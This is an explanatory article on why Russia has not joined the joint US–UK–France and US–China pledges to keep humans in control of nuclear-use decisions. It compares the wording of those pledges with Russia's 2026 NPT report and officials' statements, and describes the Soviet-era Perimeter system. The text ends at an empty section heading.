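# Russia and the pledges to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons

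## The pledges and Russia's absence from them

Some nuclear-armed states have made human-control pledges, which are public promises that people, not machines, will decide whether to use their nuclear weapons. The United States, the United Kingdom and France made one together in 2022, and the presidents of the United States and China made a shorter one in Lima in November 2024. Russia, which has one of the two largest nuclear arsenals, joined neither.

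The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) reserves the name "nuclear-weapon state" for countries that tested a nuclear device before 1967. Five qualify: the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Russia and China. Diplomats call them the P5, and call the three Western members the P3. India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea also have nuclear weapons but fall outside the category. In a workshop report by the Federation of American Scientists (2025), attendees counted every P5 state except Russia as having agreed to statements that "humans and not machines should control nuclear decision making". In March 2026 Russia gave a similar assurance in its national report to the NPT review conference, which the treaty's parties hold about every five years. Russia has still not made this pledge in a joint text with any other state.

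### What "human control" can cover

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, means the people, sensors, links and procedures a state uses to order nuclear weapons into use or hold them back. Its designers must ensure that a weapon always works when the leader orders it and never goes off without an order, which are competing demands. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* lists five functions that the US military assigns to the command-and-control part. They are force management (assigning, training and maintaining the forces), planning (writing and revising plans for their use), situation monitoring (collecting and assessing information, including warnings of an attack), decision-making, and force direction (carrying the decision to the forces).

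Only one of those five functions is the decision to launch. A narrow pledge of human control reserves that decision for a person, while a wide one also keeps people in charge of the information that leads up to it and the orders that follow from it.

During a missile alarm, software could combine satellite and radar data, report a probable attack and rank the possible responses, and a president might then have a few minutes to pick one. This would satisfy the narrow pledge, because a human would have made the decision. In *AI and Nuclear Weapons*, a talk to a plenary of the Pugwash movement of scientists, Lin (2025) asked what the phrase "human in the loop" is worth if the president is "informed only by screens driven by GPT". He assumed the phrase covers the launch decision, but left open whether it also covers the assessment of early-warning data or recommendations on targets. He doubted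 that having a person somewhere in the loop guarantees enough human judgment. Presenters at the Federation of American Scientists' workshop were less worried about AI outputs that people can check without time pressure than about outputs that feed a rapid decision and that nobody can validate before acting.

The same problem arises after the decision. In ChinaTalk's interview *Nukes and AI*, Pranay Vaddi, who was senior director for arms control on President Biden's National Security Council, described a president approving one option from a war plan, after which autonomous weapons already in the region find and strike their targets without further approval. His example raises the question of whether the one approval counts as human control over every strike. Vaddi said that no American nuclear delivery system has such autonomy today, and that the scenario was perhaps thirty years away. The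 other guest, Chris McGuire, who had worked on nuclear policy at the State Department, would insist that a human make the first decision to use nuclear weapons. After that, he expects people to delegate a good deal, some of it possibly to AI.

Neither man wants AI kept out of NC3 altogether. McGuire called that position "profoundly wrong" because he expects AI to improve early warning and detection. Daryl Kimball, the executive director of the Arms Control Association, is much more worried. In the association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), he argued that the speed AI makes possible may weaken human oversight of both a decision and the plans behind it. He also quoted the commander of US nuclear forces, who said in March 2026 that AI and machine learning "are now integral" to the command's mission of analysing large streams of data. A government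 can use AI heavily in that way without breaking a narrow pledge.

### The wording of the pledges

The idea entered American policy through the National Security Commission on AI, an expert body led by former Google chief Eric Schmidt, which in 2021 recommended restrictions on AI in decisions to use nuclear weapons. McGuire recalls proposing a sentence to that effect in mid-2021, when he worked at the White House. He says Defense Department officials found it odd because they could not see why anyone would hand such a decision to a machine. He thinks the sentence got through partly because they had larger matters to fight over.

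The earliest of the public texts is a working paper for the NPT review conference held in New York from 1 to 26 August 2022. In *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), dated 29 July, France, the United Kingdom and the United States listed nine steps to reduce nuclear risk. In the seventh they promised, "consistent with long-standing policy", to maintain "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign ..." on the employment of nuclear weapons. This wording covers the warning data and advice that inform a decision as well as the orders that carry it out, though the paper does not mention artificial intelligence.

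The American pledge appeared in the U.S. Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review*, a statement of the administration's nuclear policy. It committed the United States to keep a human "in the loop" for every action "critical to informing and executing decisions" by the president to begin or end the use of nuclear weapons. The pledge applies only to the United States and closes a paragraph on accidental and unauthorised launch, after passages on alert levels and on the sensors that detect an attack.

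Vaddi remembers the Review as the first such commitment among the five, with Britain and France adopting versions later that year. But the Pentagon released the Review's unclassified text on 27 October 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022), three months after the P3 paper. The US nuclear-weapons agency NNSA records that Congress received a classified version in March 2022. If that version already contained the sentence, Vaddi's order is right for the drafting, but the P3 paper was still the first commitment that Russia or the public could read.

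China made its pledge two years later, in different wording. Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and, according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This pledge is the narrow kind, covering only the decision and omitting the words "informing" and "executing". The readout separately reports that the two leaders stressed prudence in developing military AI, without mentioning nuclear forces. Dawn reported that China's own summary of the meeting echoed the point.

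Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that day that it was the first time the two countries had made this statement (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). He saw no imminent risk that anyone would hand nuclear weapons over to AI, and presented the statement as a basic principle on which the two countries could build. Vaddi, who served in the same administration, says the statement took a couple of years to obtain. He describes it as "less expansive" than the earlier texts and would not call it an agreement, though he considers it a success to have got the same sentence into both sides' accounts of a meeting.

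There is therefore no single pledge that Russia could have joined. The P3 and Lima texts contain different commitments, and a state might accept the Lima text while objecting to the P3 one. China may be such a state. In September 2024 it did not sign a declaration that contained the wider formula, and two months later it accepted the narrow one. This is weak evidence, because the declaration covered military AI as a whole and China could have objected to other parts of it. When a reporter in Lima asked Sullivan whether Beijing had changed its position, he declined to speak for the Chinese side.

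### The American appeals to Russia

Sullivan had raised the idea for all five nuclear-weapon states well before Lima, in a speech to the Arms Control Association's annual forum in Washington on 2 June 2023 (*Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, 2023). According to Breaking Defense, he argued that the P5 could start with a shared system for notifying one another of missile launches. That "small step" might build momentum for others, and the first he named was keeping a human in the loop for the command, control and deployment of nuclear weapons. The Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into arms control talks* described the aim more strongly, as a global accord under which AI could never authorise nuclear use without a human in the decision loop.

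Within three days of the speech, the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitri Peskov, called Sullivan's remarks "important and positive", according to the Arms Control Association. But he was responding to a much larger offer in the speech, to begin talks without preconditions on nuclear risks and on what should follow New START, the US–Russian treaty on strategic weapons that was due to expire in 2026, so his words are not evidence of what Russia thought about keeping a human in the loop.

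The plainer appeal came on 2 May 2024, when Paul Dean, principal deputy assistant secretary in the State Department's arms control bureau, held an online briefing for journalists in Asia and the Pacific. In the transcript, the U.S. State Department's *Digital Press Briefing with Paul Dean* (2024), a correspondent asks him about cyberattacks, the speed of automated decisions and American discussions with China, without mentioning Russia or nuclear weapons. Dean raised nuclear weapons himself and restated the narrow form of the commitment that the United States had made with Britain and France, that only a human being would decide on the use of nuclear weapons. He added, "We would welcome a similar statement by China and the Russian Federation." He thought that it would be "very welcomed in a P5 context".

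The Japan Times (2024) reported that a senior US official had "urged" the two countries to match the Western declarations. That fairly summarises the intent, but Dean's wording in the transcript is milder. He proposed no text or meeting and set no date. By naming the P5, he did suggest a setting in which Russia would have been a co-author, as it was not for the P3 paper. Earlier in the same briefing, he had criticised Russia for ceasing to implement New START and said that progress on nuclear stability needs "a willing partner". The public request was one official's invitation, made in answer to a question about something else. Officials may also have made the request through diplomatic channels.

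### Invited, asked, present or voting

On 16 February 2023, Bonnie Jenkins of the US State Department launched an American declaration on military AI, saying "We invite all states to join us" (Reuters, *US issues declaration on responsible use of AI in the military*, 2023). In September 2024, governments met in Seoul for the second summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), a series that the Netherlands and South Korea had begun the year before. The declaration adopted there called for human control over the use of nuclear weapons, and China did not sign it. Russia was absent. According to Energy Daily, the organisers had not invited it because of its invasion of Ukraine.

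The third was at the United Nations. The General Assembly's disarmament committee approved a resolution about the risks of AI in NC3 on 6 November 2025, by 115 votes to 8 with 44 abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The full Assembly passed it on 1 December as Resolution 80/23.

| Date | Occasion | Was Russia invited, asked, present or voting? | Source |
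|---|---|---|---|
| 1–26 August 2022 | NPT review conference, New York, which received the P3 paper | Present. The P3 offered their list to the whole conference and made no separate request to Russia on human control | France, the United Kingdom and the United States |
| 16 February 2023 | US declaration on military AI | Invited, along with all other states | Reuters |
| 2 June 2023 | Sullivan's speech, Washington | Addressed in public as one of the P5 | Breaking Defense |
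| 2 May 2024 | Dean's press briefing | Asked in public, by name, together with China | U.S. State Department |
| September 2024 | REAIM summit, Seoul | Not invited | Energy Daily |
| 16 November 2024 | Biden–Xi meeting, Lima | Not a party, as the meeting was bilateral | White House |
| 6 November and 1 December 2025 | UN votes on Resolution 80/23 | Present and voting, against on both dates | Arms Control Association; United Nations |

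Writers who say that Russia "refused" to pledge human control may mean any of four things, and the evidence for each is different. The most literal meaning is that someone asked Russia for the pledge and Russia said no. Sullivan's speech and Dean's briefing are the possible requests, and the open invitation of February 2023 is a weaker candidate. To count as a refusal in this sense, a Russian official must have rejected the specific idea of a human-control statement. Neither silence nor Peskov's friendly answer on another subject would meet that test.

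Nobody offered Russia a place in Seoul or Lima, so it did not refuse to join. It is less clear whether Russia refused at the New York conference. Russia attended, and the P3 declared themselves ready to work with others on risk-reduction measures that the conference could endorse, including human control. But the opening paragraph of their paper condemned Russia's "unprovoked and unlawful war of aggression" and its "reckless nuclear actions". Russia could have backed the human-control clause in negotiations, but it could hardly have signed the paper. Russia also blocked the conference's final document. The Lawyers Committee on Nuclear Policy's *2022 NPT Review Conference* (2022) attributes this to passages on the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine, which have nothing to do with AI or launch decisions.

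The third meaning is a vote against a text, and it is the only one for which Russia's conduct is indisputably on record. It is much less certain what the vote shows about Russia's position on human control. The United Nations gives the final tally as 118 to 9 with 44 abstentions. The nine opponents included the United States, the United Kingdom and France, which had all already made the wide version of the pledge. If their votes did not withdraw that pledge, Russia's vote on the same day cannot by itself show that Russia rejects the principle.

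Russia declined to join other states' pledges, then gave much the same assurance alone in March 2026. "Refusal" here refers to joining other states and to the form of the pledge, and any account of Russia's reasons has to rely on what its officials have said.

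## What Russian officials have said

Russia's leaders wrote rules on who may order a nuclear strike well before any foreign government asked them about AI. The rules are in formal documents that the president approves. Officials have discussed AI mostly in interviews or in speeches about other kinds of weapon. The Foreign Ministry covered both subjects together in the national report of March 2026, which is the closest Russia has come to pledging to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons.

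### The president's decision in Russian doctrine

Two documents contain the rule. The first is the Military Doctrine, which Vladimir Putin approved on 25 December 2014. Its Russian text, the President of Russia's *Военная доктрина Российской Федерации* (2014), sets out the official view of how the country prepares for and conducts its armed defence. The second deals only with nuclear deterrence. Putin approved the current version by Executive Order 991 on 19 November 2024, and the official English text is the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (2024). The US Naval War College's informal translation, the Russia Maritime Studies Institute's *Fundamentals of the State Policy of the Russian Federation* (2024), has a similar title, while the English text of the national report calls the same document "Basic Principles of State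 Policy".

In its national report, Russia cites both documents as stating that the president makes the decision to use nuclear weapons. The rule predates the 2024 text. The state news agency TASS (2020) reported it in nearly the same words when Russia published the previous version of its deterrence policy in June 2020.

Russia already had the rule in 2020, two years before the P3 made their pledge, so it did not originate as a response to Biden and Xi, who met in Lima three days before Putin approved the 2024 version. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons* (2026), the 2024 revision broadened the range of situations in which Russia might use nuclear weapons.

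The rule gives the president, not his subordinates, the authority to order the use of nuclear weapons, so a general who launched a missile on his own initiative would break it. It excludes machines only by implication, since a machine cannot be president. It does not cover the information that reaches the president or what happens after he gives the order.

### Ryabkov and Peskov on AI

Sergei Ryabkov, the deputy foreign minister who handles arms control and relations with the United States, was asked at a Moscow conference whether Russia could ensure its nuclear security in an era of AI competition. He said it could, because recent groundwork in nuclear deterrence would keep Russia secure "for decades to come", according to Reuters' *Russia has nuclear advances for an AI era*. He also warned that the West underestimated Russia's readiness to defend its interests and might make a mistake,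 and said Russia would try not to make one.

Ryabkov was discussing whether Russia's deterrent would hold up as other countries' AI improved. He did not describe any use of AI in Russian command systems or discuss who decides to launch, though the headline, about nuclear advances "for an AI era", could lead readers to think he did.

The date of his remark is uncertain because Reuters says the conference was on a Tuesday but not which one. Reuters describes relations between Moscow and Washington as their worst since 1962 because of the conflict in Ukraine, so he was probably speaking after the invasion of February 2022. He may have spoken before or after May 2024, when Paul Dean of the State Department said that Washington would welcome a human-control statement from Russia. The remark therefore cannot be treated as Russia's reply to Dean, and its content does not respond to him anyway.

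Dmitri Peskov, the Kremlin's spokesman, made the broader claim in an interview that AI will never replace a human being or become a living consciousness. TASS reported the interview on 12 February, without giving the year. In his view, a machine can have intelligence, but only something alive can have consciousness. He compared wariness about AI with the revolts against the first machines in England, and said that people now find machines useful.

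Peskov did not mention weapons when he said "never." He was reassuring people about a technology that he expects them to accept. Taken alone, the word would be a sweeping pledge, but his remark is consistent with almost any policy on nuclear weapons, including human control of them.

### The assurance of March 2026

The 2010 NPT review conference, the last to reach consensus, called on all parties to submit national reports and on the five nuclear-weapon states to report on disarmament. Russia published an advance version of its latest report on 2 March 2026, according to the analyst Nikolai Sokov in the European Leadership Network's *P5 perspectives on the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (2026). The 2026 conference opened in New York eight weeks later. The United Nations probably circulated the report as conference document NPT/CONF.2026/14, which the Congressional Research Service (2026) cites.

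Strategic Simplicity's *Messages from Moscow* (2026), an article in a newsletter on nuclear policy, contains the English text of the three-sentence passage on human control. Russia first recalls the doctrine's rule about the president. It then states that in "the field of nuclear weapons" it continuously "ensures decisive human involvement and judgment", including "strict control" by the country's highest military and political leadership. Finally, it declares that this approach "remains an absolute constant" amid technological progress.

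*МИД* (the Russian abbreviation for the Foreign Ministry), a report in the Moscow newspaper Kommersant, quotes the original Russian as «определяющая вовлеченность и суждение человека». The adjective «определяющая» comes from the verb for "determine", so "determining" would be as good a translation as "decisive". Either way, the person's part settles the outcome, which leaves room for software to play a smaller part. The "absolute constant" is «непреложная константа» in Russian, and «непреложный» means immutable or beyond dispute. The verbs are all in the present tense, but by calling its practice immutable, the government is also telling others what to expect from it.

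Kommersant's summary goes further than the ministry's three-sentence text. According to the newspaper, the Russian authorities "still" («по-прежнему») hold that a human must take all key decisions on nuclear weapons, even as technologies such as AI develop. The ministry does not list key decisions or use the word "must", and it refers to "technological progress" without naming AI. Kommersant's reading is reasonable, but quoting the summary as Russia's commitment would overstate that commitment.

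The reference to "strict control" by the top leadership may also be meant to defend Russia's deployment of nuclear weapons to Belarus, which critics say may conflict with the treaty's ban on transferring nuclear weapons to other states. Elsewhere in the report, Russia answers that control over its nuclear weapons "is centralized in all cases" and that it transfers this control to nobody. The words "human" and "judgment" and the mention of technological progress do not help that argument, so the ministry must have included them with technology in mind.

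Strategic Simplicity describes the statement as encouraging and as the first of its kind from Russia that its writer knew of. The article also suggests that Russia may have been responding to the non-nuclear states it was about to meet in New York, rather than to Washington. The Non-Aligned Movement (a large group of mostly developing countries), the New Agenda Coalition (a smaller group that presses for disarmament) and Brazil had all called for commitments on human control in their papers for the conference. Russia had voted against Resolution 80/23, on AI in nuclear command, three months before. The passage mentions neither the P3 pledge nor the Lima statement.

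### Comparison with the P3 and Lima texts

| | P3 paper, July 2022 | Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | Russian national report, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What humans keep | "Human control and involvement" | "Human control" | "Decisive human involvement and judgment", including "strict control" by the top leadership |
| What it covers | All actions critical to informing and executing a decision on use | The decision to use nuclear weapons | "The field of nuclear weapons", with no stages listed |
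| Does it name AI? | No | Not in the sentence on nuclear weapons | No, it refers to "technological progress" |
| Practice or promise? | A promise to maintain a long-standing policy | An affirmed "need to maintain" control | A description of present practice, which Russia calls constant |
| Who is bound? | Three governments, in one joint paper | Two governments, through their presidents | Russia alone |
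| Source | France, the United Kingdom and the United States | White House | Strategic Simplicity; Kommersant |

None of the three texts is a treaty, and none mentions AI in the sentence that contains the commitment, so Russia is not unusual in omitting the term.

Russia's wording is wider than the Lima statement's, since "the field of nuclear weapons" covers more than the decision to use them. Read literally, it includes warning, planning, storage and launch, which is at least as much as the P3 promised. But the P3 specified which actions they meant, so a critic could ask whether a person still controls a particular one, such as assessing an early-warning alarm. Because Russia did not specify any actions, it could maintain that human involvement had been decisive overall if software assessed the alarm and the president made the final choice. Under the P3 text, a critic could ask who controlled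 the "informing" of that choice.

"Involvement" and "control" also differ in degree. The P3 promised both for every critical action, while Russia reserves "control" for the top leadership and uses "involvement and judgment" for the rest. This may be no more than a drafter's choice, since exercising judgment requires more than being present. A president who approves whatever a screen recommends has formal control but may not have exercised much judgment.

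The Russian and P3 texts differ less than their wording suggests. Russia describes what it does now, and the P3 promised to keep doing what they already did. Other states would have clearer grounds for complaint if a country broke a promise than if its description of its practice became outdated, but Russia weakened that distinction by calling its practice immutable.

The largest difference is that Russia wrote its passage alone and can interpret or revise it without consulting anybody. The P3 agreed on their sentence together, and the United States and China did the same with theirs.

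### Official statements after the report

Konstantin Vorontsov, deputy director of the Foreign Ministry's department for non-proliferation and arms control, spoke about military AI in general at the UN Disarmament Commission in New York on 13 April 2026. In the Russian text of the speech, Vorontsov (2026) called human control an important element in ensuring that states comply with international law, but said that its specific forms and methods should be left to each state. He also argued that weapons with AI can outperform a human operator and reduce the harm caused by an operator's mistakes, mental state or moral and religious attitudes.

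Vorontsov's argument is in some tension with the national report, which presents human judgment as the safeguard, whereas he described it partly as a source of error when discussing other weapons. The two positions are compatible if Russia regards nuclear weapons as a special case, and the ministry did limit the March assurance to them. Russian diplomats do not praise human judgment whenever military technology comes up, so the ministry probably chose the phrase with some care, which makes the assurance a little more informative.

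At the review conference, the head of the Russian delegation, Ambassador-at-Large Andrey Belousov, did not repeat the assurance in either of his two main speeches. In the general debate on 29 April, Belousov (2026) read out a message in which Putin called Russia a responsible party to the treaty. Belousov then referred delegates to the national report for the steps Russia had taken to carry out the treaty. He spoke at length about Iran, the British and French arsenals and New START, but not about AI or human control.

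The second speech, on 5 May, was to the committee on nuclear disarmament, where the subject of human control would have fitted best. Belousov (2026) said concern about the risk of nuclear conflict was justified and linked any reduction in that risk to better relations among the nuclear powers. As an example of Russian responsibility, he cited the joint statement on preventing nuclear war that the P5 leaders issued on 3 January 2022, which he said Russia had initiated. Again he did not mention human control. However, he pointed to two Russian working papers, numbers 38 and 39, for the wording Russia wanted in a final document, so his speeches alone do not show whether Russia proposed anything on the subject.

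Before the conference, Strategic Simplicity expressed hope that human control might become a point of agreement between Russia and the non-nuclear states. The conference ended without a final document. Belousov discussed the outcome on 11 June at a seminar in Moscow that the think tank PIR Center held with MGIMO, the Foreign Ministry's university. He said that the main division was between the nuclear-weapon states and those demanding immediate disarmament, and that he did not regard the lack of a document as a tragedy. The summary by PIR Center (2026) records no discussion of human control. Russia seems to have made its assurance in writing and not raised it again, which is odd if the purpose was to win credit with the non-nuclear states.

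The most recent official to address the subject was Oleg Postnikov, the director of Vorontsov's department. He gave an interview on 18 October 2026, ahead of a conference in Geneva on conventional weapons, and Interfax published the text as *Олег Постников*. He described human control over military AI as a principle that helps to contain its risks. He said that states decide for themselves what forms this control takes, and that they need not exercise it only through direct operation («путем прямого управления»). He also argued that AI's speed and its skill in analysing large quantities of data help to reduce risk.

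Postnikov did not mention nuclear weapons either. If the ministry understands "decisive human involvement" in the same flexible way, the national report would be compatible with a good deal of automation in warning and planning. This is an inference, and the ministry may well hold nuclear weapons to a stricter standard.

Vorontsov, Belousov and Postnikov did not refer to Dean's invitation of May 2024 or to the Lima statement. None of them rejected the idea of a human-control statement, so none refused in the most literal sense. A Russian official may have answered the invitation or the statement at a press briefing or in private. Strategic Simplicity says that nothing similar preceded the report, but this remark is about statements of the principle, not replies to a request, so it does not rule out an answer.

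### How Russian experts describe the official line

Journalists sometimes attribute to Russia the views of specialists who work near the government. One specialist they quote is Vadim Kozyulin, chief research fellow at the Foreign Ministry's Diplomatic Academy. In a Lenta.ru article of 5 October 2026, *Раскрыта главная особенность использования Россией ИИ в военной сфере*, he said that Russia consistently emphasises the human role in the military use of AI. He said that using AI does not release a person, a command or a state from responsibility under humanitarian law. He also said that autonomy in some technical functions does not create an "irresponsible" weapon, because people and state bodies decide to develop, deploy and use it.

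Kozyulin's employer belongs to the ministry, but he was giving his own assessment and does not speak for the ministry. He was also describing responsibility more than control. A commander can bear full legal responsibility for a weapon that chose its target without him. Kozyulin did not discuss nuclear forces, but an automatic launch system would meet his standard if people had designed and activated it, even if nobody approved the launch itself. A human-control pledge is supposed to rule out such a launch.

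Lenta.ru also cited a Washington Post report that Russia and the United States had jointly removed several provisions on human control over AI decisions from a text on autonomous weapons at talks in Geneva. Kozyulin's phrase "consistently emphasises" is therefore a fair description of Russian statements, but less so of Russian negotiating.

Sokov, who reviewed the national report for the European Leadership Network, found that Russia strongly favours reliable direct communication between governments and militaries and supports existing measures such as advance notice of missile launches, but offers little else to reduce nuclear risk. He did not comment on the passage about human judgment, which Strategic Simplicity placed first among the report's positive news. He may have seen nothing new in a statement that Russia's president and generals are in charge of its weapons.

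### Whether the doctrine makes a pledge unnecessary

Mail.ru's *Россия не согласна с навязыванием полного отказа от ядерного оружия*, a news item on the review conference, reports an earlier remark by Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov that the nuclear doctrine contains all the necessary rules and that only the president has the right to command nuclear weapons. His verb, «распоряжаться», means having something at one's disposal, which is broader than deciding to use it. The item does not include the question he was answering, so he may not have been talking about AI.

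The argument is that Russian doctrine already excludes a decision by a machine because it gives the decision to the president. The president approved that doctrine himself, and it instructs the Russian armed forces, whereas the Lima statement was a sentence in two governments' accounts of a meeting. A state with the stronger guarantee gains nothing by adding the weaker one, and signing might even suggest that the matter had been in doubt. Pentagon officials reacted in much the same way when Chris McGuire proposed the American sentence in 2021.

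Centralised authority over nuclear weapons did not stop other nuclear powers from making a pledge, and France is the best example. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Declared Nuclear Policies by NPT NWSs* (2026), a collection of official texts, includes the French strategic review of July 2025, under which the use of nuclear weapons is "the sole responsibility of the President of the Republic". The French government presents this doctrine as unchanged through successive presidencies, and France still joined the 2022 pledge. China's policy paper of November 2025, in the same collection, describes a highly centralised command in which units follow the orders of the Central Military Commission, and Xi had accepted the Lima sentence a year earlier. The American pledge names the president as the person who decides. Centralised authority could explain why Russia felt no urgency,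 but not why it stayed out when the others joined. France, however, was signing alongside allies, while Russia would have been signing alongside governments that were arming Ukraine.

The argument is strong when applied to the Lima statement, which, like the doctrine, concerns only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It fails when applied to the P3 text, because that pledge also covers "informing" the decision and the doctrine's rule does not.

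The Congressional Research Service lists five situations in which the president could authorise nuclear use under Russia's doctrine, and two of them depend on "the receipt of reliable data". One is a ballistic missile attack on Russia or its allies, and the other is a mass launch of aircraft and other air and space weapons that cross the Russian border. In both cases the president might have to decide before any weapon had landed, relying on sensors and analysts. People or software would have to judge whether the data were reliable. If software got that judgment wrong and the president trusted it, he would still have made the decision himself, as the doctrine requires.

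Kommersant raised this danger in its article on the national report, citing a Foreign Affairs piece on how AI could lead decision-makers to see a threat where there is none. A promise about warning data would therefore add to the doctrine, and it would not have to forbid AI. The United States uses machine learning to analyse data for its nuclear command and has kept the wider wording.

In March 2026 the ministry quoted the rule about the president and then added two sentences about involvement, judgment and technological progress, so someone in Moscow thought the rule left something unsaid. This also counts against the claim that nothing needs adding. It weakens that claim as an explanation of why Russia has made no joint pledge, since by then Russia had accepted that saying more was useful and had still said it alone.

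The remaining limit is that the rule works only if the president is alive and can be reached. During the Cold War, Soviet engineers built a system called Perimeter, also known as "Dead Hand", to order retaliation if an attack destroyed the leadership.

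## The Perimeter system as an explanation

Some people explain Russia's absence from the joint pledges by pointing to Perimeter, its partly automated system for launching missiles. A government with such a system might hesitate to promise that humans will always decide, because other governments would ask whether the system breaks the promise. Some of them also think that Russia needs Perimeter. The summary of ChinaTalk's interview on nuclear weapons and AI includes the view that the United States does not need an automated nuclear chain of command "but Russia does."

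Another version of the argument would hold even if Perimeter no longer worked. If NATO governments suspect that a Russian launch might not depend on a person's willingness to carry it out, they may behave more cautiously in a crisis, and Russia would give up that advantage by making a clear pledge. Some analysts attribute Russia's attitude to human control to a desire for strategic advantage, according to *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. The Russian position mentioned in the report, that talks on governing military AI are premature because states lack a common understanding, concerns AI in general and is only indirect evidence about nuclear launches.

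### How Perimeter works

Perimeter is a backup to the normal chain of command. Officers with the "nuclear briefcases" accompany the president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff at all times, according to Russian Life (2025), summarising an investigation by the Russian outlet Dossier Center. The Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Command and Control* describes how this chain worked during the false alarm of 1995, when Russian radar operators mistook a scientific rocket for a missile from an American submarine. They alerted a general on duty, who sent the warning to the highest levels, and Kazbek, the electronic command network, went into operation. The general may have feared that even one missile could disable the command system with an electromagnetic pulse before a larger attack.

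Soviet engineers built Perimeter with that sort of attack in mind, and Moscow did not publicize the system. Bruce Blair, an American analyst and former missile launch officer, publicly described it in 1993. Later accounts rely heavily on Valery Yarynich, a retired Soviet colonel who had worked on the system, and on David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009). These accounts agree on the outline but differ on details.

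Someone has to turn the system on. Warrior Maven's *This Might Be Russia's Scariest Doomsday Weapon* quotes Hoffman's account, in which a "higher authority" that feared a nuclear attack would flip the switch, giving a "permission sanction". Duty officers would then hurry to concrete globes deep underground, which they called *shariki*, or little balls. The phrase "higher authority" leaves open whether the president has to flip the switch himself.

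Once switched on, the system looks for signs that nuclear weapons have exploded on the country's territory. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) lists radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors, while *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand* (Beudot) lists seismic, light and pressure data. Combining several kinds of measurement presumably lowers the chance that an earthquake or an ordinary explosion will be mistaken for a nuclear strike.

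The system then checks whether it is still connected to the General Staff's war room. IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded* describes two outcomes. If the link works and no further sign of attack appears for some time, probably between 15 minutes and an hour, the system shuts down, on the assumption that officials who could order a counterattack have survived. If the link has failed, launch authority passes immediately to whoever is on duty in the bunker, bypassing the usual layers of command. That person might be a minister sent there during the crisis or a 25-year-old junior officer.

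The people in the bunker then choose whether to launch. According to Beudot, there were three duty officers there when the system entered service in 1985. If they decide to launch, they fire command missiles without contacting the missile crews. The command missiles, which Warrior Maven says are modified SS-17 intercontinental missiles, carry transmitters that broadcast the launch order as they fly over the country. Ordinary missiles that have survived in their silos receive the signal and launch, even if their own crews are dead.

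People act at two points, when a leader turns Perimeter on and when an officer in the bunker decides to fire. In between, sensors and computers determine that an attack has occurred, that the leadership is gone and that the officer now has authority. Once the officer fires, nobody else can stop the launch by refusing to turn a key.

Descriptions of Perimeter as automatic are partly right. RAND, an American research organisation, defines it as a system that allows a launch "without oversight or real-time commands from national leadership". This is accurate but leaves out the officers in the bunker, who are not the national leadership. The Moscow Times (2020) went further and said the system would reportedly trigger missile launches automatically. Hoffman writes that Soviet planners considered a version without people, in which computers would have ordered the launch once the leaders were dead,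 but rejected it. The nickname "Dead Hand" fits that version better than the one they built, which may explain some of the confusion.

Yarynich regarded the system as a restraint. A leader who receives an uncertain warning may feel he has to fire within minutes or lose the ability to fire. With Perimeter on, he can wait, because retaliation will follow even if the warning was correct and he dies. If Russian officials share this view, they have a reason to keep Perimeter that doesn't depend on trusting machines more than people.

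### What is known of its status today

General Sergei Karakaev, the commander of Russia's Strategic Rocket Forces, told the newspaper Komsomolskaya Pravda in 2011 that Perimeter existed and was on combat duty. In 2018 Viktor Yesin, a retired general and former chief of staff of the same forces, said it was functioning and "has even been improved", according to Warrior Maven. But he added that Russia would have few missiles left to launch by the time the system came into use. Warrior Maven points out that he did not explain what "improved" or even "functioning" meant.

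Schwartz and Horowitz write more cautiously that Perimeter "may still be active in some form today". In November 2020 Putin urged officials to keep upgrading the nuclear command systems no matter how modern they already were, according to The Moscow Times, but his quoted remarks do not mention Perimeter. On 27 February 2022, days after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine began, he put the deterrent forces on a special regime of combat duty. The command centres of the rocket forces, two fleets and long-range aviation have worked under that regime since, according to Russian Life. Pavel Podvig, a physicist who studies Russia's nuclear forces, thought at the time that the order had probably enabled the command system to transmit a launch order, which it cannot do in peacetime. Nobody outside the Russian command can say whether Perimeter was also turned on.

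The technical changes since 1985 are also unknown. Russia may have moved the command transmitters to a newer missile, replaced the sensors or added software that learns from data. There is no public evidence that it has removed the officers.

### Automation, AI and predelegation

Discussions of Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, tend to confuse automation with AI. Automation means that a machine carries out a step without a person. The machine may simply apply fixed rules that an engineer wrote down, and Schwartz and Horowitz put Dead Hand in this category. They use the term AI only for machine-learning programs, which infer patterns from training data and then act without explicit instructions. People find it harder to see how such a program reached its answer. It also has very little to learn from, because nobody has data on real nuclear wars.

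Predelegation needs no machine. A leader authorises officers in advance to launch under stated conditions, for instance if they lose contact with the capital during an attack. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) report in *Out of the Loop*, an earlier version of their study, that American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan did this in various circumstances. The danger is that an officer might launch without good cause.

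According to published accounts, Perimeter is predelegation with an automated trigger. The leader gives permission in advance, fixed rules determine when it takes effect, and a person then uses it. Perimeter needs no AI, so a state could promise to keep AI out of launch decisions and leave the system unchanged. The human-control pledges are stricter in this respect because they reserve decisions for humans without naming a technology, and so cover old rule-based computers as well as new learning programs.

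### A Perimeter launch under each pledge

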